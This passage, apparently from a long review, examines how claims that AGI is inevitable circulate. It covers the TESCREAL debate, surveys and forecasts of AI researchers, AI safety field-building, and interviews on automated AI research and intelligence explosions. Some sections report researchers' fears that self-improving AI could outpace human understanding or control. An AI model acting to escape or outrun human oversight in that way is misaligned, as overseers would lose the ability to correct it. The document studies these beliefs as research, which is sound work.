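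The vagueness of the word "AI" may make it easier to claim that AI is inevitable. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) discusses a dozen common stories about AI, from machine autonomy to mass unemployment, though Rehak says it is not a systematic survey. Rehak calls the term "Zeitgeist AI" when it is used so loosely that it covers apps, statistics and ordinary software. A German report from 2022 found that public authorities often applied the label "AI" to projects that used conventional technology. If everything digital is called AI, a speaker can cite the spread of almost any software as proof that AI is unstoppable, and listeners may take this to include superintelligence.

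An analyst who calls a story exaggerated also makes a claim about the technology, and that claim can go out of date. Rehak wrote that language models can only imitate the style of existing texts and recombine their words. AI systems built on such models have since proved theorems that no mathematician had proved.

Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts US commentary on AI by its claims about whether AI is good or bad, how well it works, and how quickly it will advance and spread. "Hype" and "doom" both present AI as powerful and fast-moving, and differ only on whether it is good. "Denial" presents AI as harmful, ineffective and slow to improve. "Normalcy" presents it as a moderately useful technology that will take decades to spread, as electricity did. Morris argues from well-known examples, so the paper does not show how common each view is.

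None of Morris's three dimensions covers whether people can change the outcome. Yudkowsky, who campaigns for a halt, would be classed as doom along with a pessimist who sees no point in campaigning. Morris does give self-driving cars as an example of people slowing a technology down. Public distrust and regulation have helped to delay them, even though some already have better safety records than human drivers.

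### Singularity thinking as a religion or ideology

Some scholars trace confidence in the singularity to older patterns of belief. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found people who feel out of place in the present world, expect a perfect new one and hope to enter it in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, people would do this by transferring their minds to machines.

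The comparison to religion fits Kurzweil quite well, but it fits Good's argument and the models of automated research much less well, since neither involves eternal life. A resemblance to religion also doesn't make a forecast false. An astronomer who predicts a catastrophic asteroid impact is also predicting the end of the world, and whether that prediction is right depends on the asteroid's orbit.

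Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political argument in a 2024 paper introduced by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that AGI is too poorly defined to be properly tested for safety. They therefore ask why so many organisations treat building it as an unquestioned goal. They answer that the values behind the goal come from Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to "improve" the human race by controlling who had children.

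"TESCREAL" is their name for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists favour using technology to enhance people, and extropians and cosmists look forward to new kinds of minds that spread through space. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason. Effective altruists use evidence to try to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future.

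The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses such critics of the genetic fallacy, judging an idea by its origin. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist, but his views do not affect whether r is above or below 1, which determines whether automated research would speed up.

The reply is less effective against the rest of the paper, because Gebru and Torres mainly criticise a goal. They also claim that racism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The movement's history might be a reason to look for them, but the evidence would have to come from what its members say and do now. A view's origins can also affect how much weight to give to agreement about it, which is why Fisher and Severini doubted the expert surveys Bostrom used.

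*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same kind of argument against the critics. It traces their talk of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming perfect age, to theological and political debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. This reply has the same weakness as the original argument, because a criticism can be correct regardless of its origin.

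Another objection is that the TESCREAL label groups people who want opposite things. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen blames people who delay AI for deaths it could have prevented. Torres also supports a moratorium, so is closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Andreessen is. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who appeared on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), object from the left. They compare the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory and call for a left-wing futurism.

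Brennan concedes that the label has some use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan suggests that Republicans and Democrats would look similar to a medieval peasant because both take elections for granted. Brennan responds to the charge that the movements form a secular religion by saying that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world and that there is nothing sinister about doing so.

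If people who share these assumptions campaign for opposite policies, the assumptions alone cannot explain what they do.

### From texts to readers

Text analysis alone cannot show whether readers believed a text or acted on it. Its best evidence of influence is one document repeating another. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a short statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as a sign that the idea is already shaping policy. The speech shows that von der Leyen or her staff knew the statement and thought it worth repeating. But the Commission had proposed its AI Act more than two years before the speech, so the statement cannot explain why the Commission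 wanted a law.

Bareis and colleagues also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. The bill would have required companies to test their most advanced models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Studying the bill's wording would reveal the same concern about catastrophe whether or not the bill had become law.

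Readers may also take away something the author did not mean. Morris notes that some people who signed the 2023 statement may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, but some headlines suggested that extinction might be near. An analyst would therefore have to code both the statement and the headlines to capture what much of the public saw without misjudging the people who signed.

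Others reject the claim that AI is inevitable. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) collects examples of people doing so and sorts them into the four kinds of action in its title. It cites reports on software that traps AI companies' data-gathering programs, on Māori efforts to protect their language from large technology firms, and on small towns that oppose data centres. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) describes queer artists who refuse to use generative AI or who remove their work from searchable websites.

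Both works focus on people who object, so they cannot show how common objection is. They do show that people can hear a claim of inevitability without accepting it. But refusal does not necessarily indicate disbelief, because an artist can refuse to use an image generator and still expect such programs to take over most commercial illustration.

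## What surveys of AI researchers show

Text analysis shows which claims people publish, but finding out how many AI researchers accept them requires a survey. The most direct evidence about belief in inevitability comes from a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL). They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, invited a random 99,516 of them in June 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies.

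Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither. The project's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its findings. That is a strong description, since almost half of the respondents did not agree with the statement.

Because the survey did not define AGI, one respondent may have pictured software that can do most office work, and another a mind far beyond any person's. The question also gave no date, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out, so the 51 per cent may include people who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2300. The figure therefore doesn't show how many researchers accept a singularity hypothesis.

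### Worries and wishes of those who think AGI inevitable

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into categories. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or the difficulty of aligning AI with human values, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Two per cent of the first group named hype, compared with 10 per cent of the second.

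These percentages represent small numbers of people. The question about worries drew 3,718 answers. If both groups answered it at the same rate as everyone else, about 95 people who believed AGI was inevitable and about nine who disagreed named existential risk or alignment.

Both differences may be mostly a matter of logic. A researcher who thinks AGI will never arrive has no reason to fear that it will kill everyone, and is likely to regard much of the talk about it as hype. The two answers may therefore express the same opinion, in which case neither caused the other. It is more surprising that about 95 per cent of those who call AGI inevitable named some other worry, so the dangers of superintelligence are evidently not the main concern for most of them.

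Believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. According to Tech Brew, 29 per cent of all respondents wanted this and about 40 per cent did not. But at least four in ten believers did not favour maximum speed, because even if everyone in the 29 per cent thought AGI inevitable, they would make up only 57 per cent of believers (29 / 51).

Optimism could explain much of the link between the two opinions. Tech Brew reports that believers were more likely to see more benefits than risks in AI, and an optimistic researcher might both expect AGI and want it soon. Analysts could check this by comparing believers and non-believers who gave the same answer about benefits and risks. If the two groups no longer differed over speed, optimism would be a better explanation than a sense that resistance is useless. But the result would still be ambiguous, because people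 who think AGI is coming anyway may persuade themselves that it will be good.

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with the UCL result, since a researcher may think AGI inevitable but expect it to require new methods. Companies have added new training methods as well as computing power since then, so AGI within a few years would not necessarily prove the 76 per cent wrong.

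The society's members also chose between two priorities. Seventy-seven per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. This result is less informative than it looks, because few people would vote against an acceptable balance of risks, and a company can claim to be doing both.

### A main worry and a probability

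Only 3 per cent of the UCL respondents named existential risk as their main worry. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by UCL team member Karanam, concludes from the survey that researchers are not concerned about it. Yet in an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

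The two results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. The UCL question measured what came to mind first, while the AI Impacts questions measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was when asked about it. A researcher who puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 10 per cent may still worry more about fraud or propaganda this year.

The UCL categories also separate existential risk (3.4 per cent) from the related concerns of alignment and control (4.0), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together they come to 12 per cent at most, as one answer could count in up to three categories. This is still a small minority, so O'Donovan and colleagues are right that public debate gives existential risk more prominence than most researchers do. Their further conclusion, that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology",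 is harder to reconcile with half of the researchers calling AGI inevitable, unless many took AGI to mean something fairly ordinary.

Many researchers are both optimistic and concerned about AI. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, while only 21 per cent were simply positive.

### How wording changes the dates

The AI Impacts survey, run in October 2023, remains the most detailed source on what researchers expect. Katja Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in October 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which describes the answers of 2,778 people whose work had appeared in six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, the lead author, also wrote the essay on slowing down AI.

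Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

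Full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet the forecast puts full automation 69 years later. Differences between the two groups of respondents probably don't explain the gap, because respondents received one question or the other at random.

Before estimating the date of full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem more distant. The question about tasks also included an instruction, absent from the other question, to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap,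 which also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The estimates also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. This gap suggests that many researchers had no settled date in mind and so were unlikely to be planning their careers around one.

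To calculate the combined date, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. If one researcher gave a 90 per cent chance by 2047 and another gave 10 per cent, the average for that year would be 50 per cent, though neither thought the chances were even.

None of these forecasts is a claim that the predicted development is inevitable. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

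Other answers suggest that researchers do think people's choices affect the pace of AI progress. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with only half as much funding, research effort or work on training data, or with a smaller fall in the cost of computing. On average, they thought each factor had contributed substantially, though many answered 0 or 100 per cent, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

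Survey respondents also chose what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. They were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not give rivals an advantage. The UCL statement about developing AI "as quickly as possible" had no such condition, so some who agreed with it may have been thinking about competitors.

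### Opinions on the intelligence explosion

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely a short argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI would speed up progress in technology, including AI itself. In less than five years, according to the argument, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the distribution of the 299 answers.

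| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Of the respondents, 53 per cent gave the argument at least about an even chance of being correct, and 71 per cent gave it no better than about an even chance. Both figures include the 24 per cent who chose about even, so believers and sceptics can each cite an accurate figure that favours their view. Very few respondents were close to certain that the argument was correct, even though the argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, and only if AI already does nearly all research.

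Other respondents answered two further questions about what would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology, such as a tenfold increase, was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10 and 60 per cent. The typical respondent thus expected enormous change to unfold over decades.

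These medians had barely changed since 2016. Only the figure for vastly better machines within thirty years was different, having risen from 50 to 60 per cent. Public debate about superintelligence grew a great deal over those seven years, so the stability is some evidence that the debate did not persuade many researchers to expect a rapid explosion. This evidence does not cover the period after 2023, when AI began to do much more of the research itself.

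In a newer study with a more specific condition, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. This separates opinions about how soon AI will be able to do research from opinions about how much difference that will make, which general questions mix together. But this was a pilot with eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The experts' median depends on the two middle answers, so it reveals little about the profession.

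### Criticism of the surveys and the replies

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also think its focus on the probability of extinction excludes other ways of describing risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that policies already rest on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. She agrees that nobody should treat the forecasts as highly reliable.

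Grace also argues that her method is stronger, citing a response rate of 15 per cent against 4 per cent for the UCL survey, but these figures count different things. Her 15 per cent is the share of working email addresses whose owners answered at least one question. The UCL team gives its own rate as 7.6 per cent, which is the share of those invited who started the survey, and its final analysis covered 4.3 per cent. Counting everyone who opened each survey as a share of all invitations gives about 16 per cent for AI Impacts and 8 per cent for UCL. Grace's rate is about twice as high on this measure, probably in part because AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and UCL paid nothing.

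A low response rate biases a survey only if people's opinions affect whether they reply. If researchers who think AGI is inevitable were one and a half times as likely as others to complete the UCL survey, their true share would be 41 per cent rather than the survey's 51. If they were less likely to reply by the same factor, it would be 61 per cent. It is therefore uncertain whether most AI researchers think AGI is inevitable, but a substantial minority almost certainly do.

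Some researchers did decline to take part because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the AI Impacts questions and chose not to answer them because he thought many reflected a "doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction left out how it would happen.

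Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of human extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because of strong views on the subject, so their estimate is a good answer to the charge that committed worriers produced the result.

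Respondents who had thought a lot about such machines gave a higher median, 9 per cent. In another survey of AI experts, from early 2025, the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety research. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to look for them. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety is the extreme case. People seldom lead work on a danger they consider trivial, so a high average among them would be a selection effect and poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

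Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Such questions are legitimate, because people can sensibly discuss the effects of an event without expecting it to happen. But news reports tend to leave out this assumption, so readers may conclude that experts think the event is certain.

The surveys' funding also raises suspicion. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the AI Impacts survey. Grace says that money for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. Public research money paid for the UCL survey, but its researchers have opinions too, and argue that policymakers should concentrate on present harms. Checking the wording of the questions, which both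 teams have published, is a better safeguard than trusting either team.

The wording of a question can have a huge effect on people's estimates of small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a forum post, describes a survey in which people gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues discuss the same result and note that the participants were members of the public with college degrees. Researchers with mathematical training may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown that their estimate of 5 per cent would hold if the question were changed in a similar way.

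The post mainly criticises a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly. In 2025 the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute at first presented as the probability of the scenario. The two can differ widely. If every panellist were sure that 25 per cent of the panel would choose rapid progress and the rest something slower, the average answer would be 25 per cent, even though all of them would be certain that most of the panel would choose something slower. The institute corrected its report after the criticism.

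Both large surveys also include few people from the companies that build the most advanced AI. Of the UCL respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. Grace and colleagues checked a sample of people who had not responded to their survey and found that industry researchers were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Academics may be a poor guide to opinion in industry, though the two groups do not always differ in the expected way. In the UCL survey, 7 per cent of researchers at firms named hype as their main worry, compared with 4 per cent of those at universities.

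### Whether AGI is always twenty years away

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away against 95 dated predictions, most of them by individuals. A little over a third placed AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when the prediction was made. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, calls this a "moving horizon" but cautions that the dataset was limited.

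Later surveys and forecasting platforms allow another test. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the earliest survey in the table, polled experts in 2012 and 2013. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts.

| When people answered | Source | Date for an even chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
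| 2016 | AI Impacts | 2061 | 45 |
| 2020 | Metaculus | about 2070 | about 50 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2047 | 24 |
| Early 2026 | Metaculus | about 2033 | about 7 |
| Spring 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 24 |

The horizons in the last column range from 7 to 50 years. They would stay at about 20 if the forecast date moved with the calendar. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the forecast event came about a year closer each year. The date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year. Definitions vary between the sources, and Metaculus uses a less demanding one than most, but the three AI Impacts figures come from the same question.

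The jump followed the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers. Researchers may have been reacting to the technology, the publicity or both. Their forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average over the same period, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The 2023 survey gave later dates than the 2016 survey for 15 of the 18 tasks that both included, but an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence. Researchers evidently did not derive the general date from their forecasts for individual tasks. Either a change of mood about AI or a belief that the new models could learn many kinds of task at once would fit this pattern.

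AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Grace wrote in the *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", but the RAND review still relied on the 2023 figures in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the most recent large panel, shown in the last row of the table. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

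The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so someone who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance at 40 per cent by 2050 and at 50 per cent only by about 2057. That is a confident forecast, but it leaves one chance in five that AGI does not arrive this century, and some people who hold that view would probably still agree that AGI is "inevitable".

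The institute surveys the same people more than once, so it can measure how their opinions change. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's ratings barely changed, but 15 per cent raised theirs by more than one point and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one. If the institute also asked whether AGI is inevitable and how fast companies should go, it could see which opinion tends to change first.

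Several of the experts' shorter-range forecasts have been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured one model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

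The panel was also divided about mathematics. The RAND review reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30 per cent or less.

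## How the ideas spread among AI researchers: interviews and community studies

Surveys show roughly how many AI researchers hold a belief, but not where they got it. A few prominent people have named a source. In a 2023 podcast interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said that around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he began to expect human-level AI within a few decades. That year, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got "many of us interested in AGI". These statements are direct evidence that the ideas reached people who later became very influential. But people can misremember why they chose a career, and interviewers seldom talk to those who read Kurzweil and chose a career outside AI.

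### Mailing lists, summits and a bestseller

In the 1990s, people who took the singularity seriously met mainly on email lists. On the Extropians list, which began in 1991, Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all discussed the future of intelligence before any of them was well known. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute helped organise the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006, where Kurzweil spoke alongside sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The Summits continued until 2012 and brought the subject to scientists, journalists and investors beyond the email lists. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they co-founded DeepMind.

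Yudkowsky launched the forum LessWrong in 2009. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent AI alignment researchers say that his writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes LessWrong as one of many "hubs" in a wider online culture that discusses the exponential growth of AI.

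Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, which made the arguments easier to cite in academic work, but acceptance still came slowly. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that AI safety still had no independent conference, though the large AI conferences regularly held workshops on it.

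Some critics see a deliberate plan in this history. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its leaders emphasised safety to make transhumanist ideas respectable. The same people did belong to several of these groups, which explains how ideas could pass between them. Proving a plan would require evidence of the leaders' intentions, because the record would look much the same if they had sincerely changed their minds about the dangers of AI.

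### How AI safety became a career

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how this loose network became a professional field. It begins with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and takes a job building language models. Eventually the student realises that one community has guided all these decisions and now influences companies, universities and governments.

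Ahmed and colleagues describe people working on AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They study four of its activities: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast of early AGI can make a career in AI safety seem urgent, and people who take up that career may write papers that later forecasters use.

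Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, made large grants to projects connected with the community. The exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but the community survived. Transformer reports that another funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "transformative AI". The article criticizes the field's close financial ties, even though Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

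*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats a warning from Ahmed and colleagues' study that a close-knit group with its own jargon may come to think alike. The risk is real, but at least one funder encouraged disagreement. In September 2022, the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

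Training programmes are now another way into the field. Applications to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs junior researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* page lists a June 2024 post titled "2022 AI Alignment Course: 5→37% working on AI safety". A course may well change people's plans, but applicants often already want to work on alignment. To measure the effect, organisers could compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

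A newer study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), analyses more than 6,000 papers from major conferences and finds that researchers on AI safety and on AI ethics mostly work with others in their own field. This supports the picture of a close-knit safety community, although ethics researchers show the same pattern. The study excludes preprints, though many safety researchers publish first, or only, as preprints or on forums. It also measures collaboration rather than belief, and researchers can read and reject the work of people they have never worked with.

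### Recursive self-improvement at a mainstream conference

In April 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on models that improve without human supervision. In *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*, Setlur, Kang and colleagues gave a practical reason for this research that does not depend on believing in a singularity. Developers were running short of good text from the internet, so models might have to learn from data that models produced.

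A year later, on 26 April 2026, ICLR held a workshop in Rio de Janeiro titled "AI with Recursive Self-Improvement". The organisers announced that recursive self-improvement was "no longer a speculative vision" and was becoming an engineering problem. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* page lists 110 papers, including work on automated AI research, which is close to what Good had in mind, and a system that improves academic presentations.

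The phrase "recursive self-improvement" then spread quickly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 173 papers on a large preprint server, up to 17 October 2026, that used the phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract.

| Period | Papers that use the phrase |
|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 20 |
| January to June 2026 | 16 |
| July 2026 | 13 |
| August 2026 | 18 |
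| September 2026 | 51 |
| 1–17 October 2026 | 55 |

Researchers were evidently writing hundreds of papers about self-improvement before many of them began to call it recursive. For *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers on AI systems that help to improve themselves or their own outputs. In the subset they used to measure growth, the number of papers rose from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Their search favoured recent work, so the true rise may be less steep.

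Mainstream machine learning researchers have adopted the vocabulary of the singularity, often for much more modest work than Good imagined, and using it does not commit them to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Chen, Wang and Qu find that nearly all the work in their collection improves a system against a fixed standard, usually with people checking the results. Of the 90 studies in the other collection that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 26 claim that the improvement process itself got better, and only four of those tested the claim by giving earlier and later versions of the process the same starting point and resources.

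### Interviews with 25 researchers

The best evidence on how researchers talk about an intelligence explosion among themselves is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants had written papers that the team found by searching for terms such as "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops, including the one on self-improving models, and ten came from professional contacts and participants' recommendations.

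Seven participants worked at frontier labs and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues told them that, past a certain point, an intelligence explosion would no longer need people.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other risks worse by speeding up everything AI can do. Seventeen feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, often because of limits on computing power or data.

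At least 11 people (20 + 16 − 25) must therefore have both ranked automated research among the worst risks and doubted that it would cause an explosion. It is reasonable to hold both views, since someone who expects AI only to double the pace of research may still think that governments would struggle to keep up.

Older ideas came up in the interviews too. One researcher at a frontier lab defended the word "singularity", "though it is mocked", and compared it to an event horizon, as Vinge did, because he could not picture what lies beyond such fast self-improvement. Another expected gradual change and objected to the "all or nothing view" that one day somebody will suddenly get self-improvement to work.

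Field developed the themes alone after reading the transcripts, so nobody could check whether a second reader would have found the same ones. For the charts that sort participants by opinion, the team had the AI model Claude classify each transcript. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's work shows why such classifications need checking. They had an AI assistant and a person code the same 30 studies independently. A third reader, who didn't know which answer was whose, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. Classifying interviews is a different task, but a similar error rate would matter in a group of 25.

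Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research models for internal use. In the detailed results, 10 of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release such models expected them to stay internal. Four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

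A larger problem is that the 25 participants were not a random sample, and 157 of the people invited did not take part. In a random sample, 20 out of 25 would be compatible with anything from about 61 to 91 per cent of the researchers represented. Here, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11 per cent, if none of those 157 shared the majority's concern, to 97 per cent, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the interviews provide no way to narrow the range.

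Recommendations make this worse, because people tend to recommend people they know. The team tried to compensate by asking for researchers who might disagree. MATS funded the study and supplied some contacts, and Krueger is a well-known advocate of work on AI risk. The interviewers therefore belonged to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, which probably helped them gain access to lab staff but may also have attracted participants who already took the subject seriously.

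### The split between labs and universities

Field and colleagues found that participants at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. All participants who worked at a frontier lab at the time reported regular discussions of recursive improvement at work. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them.

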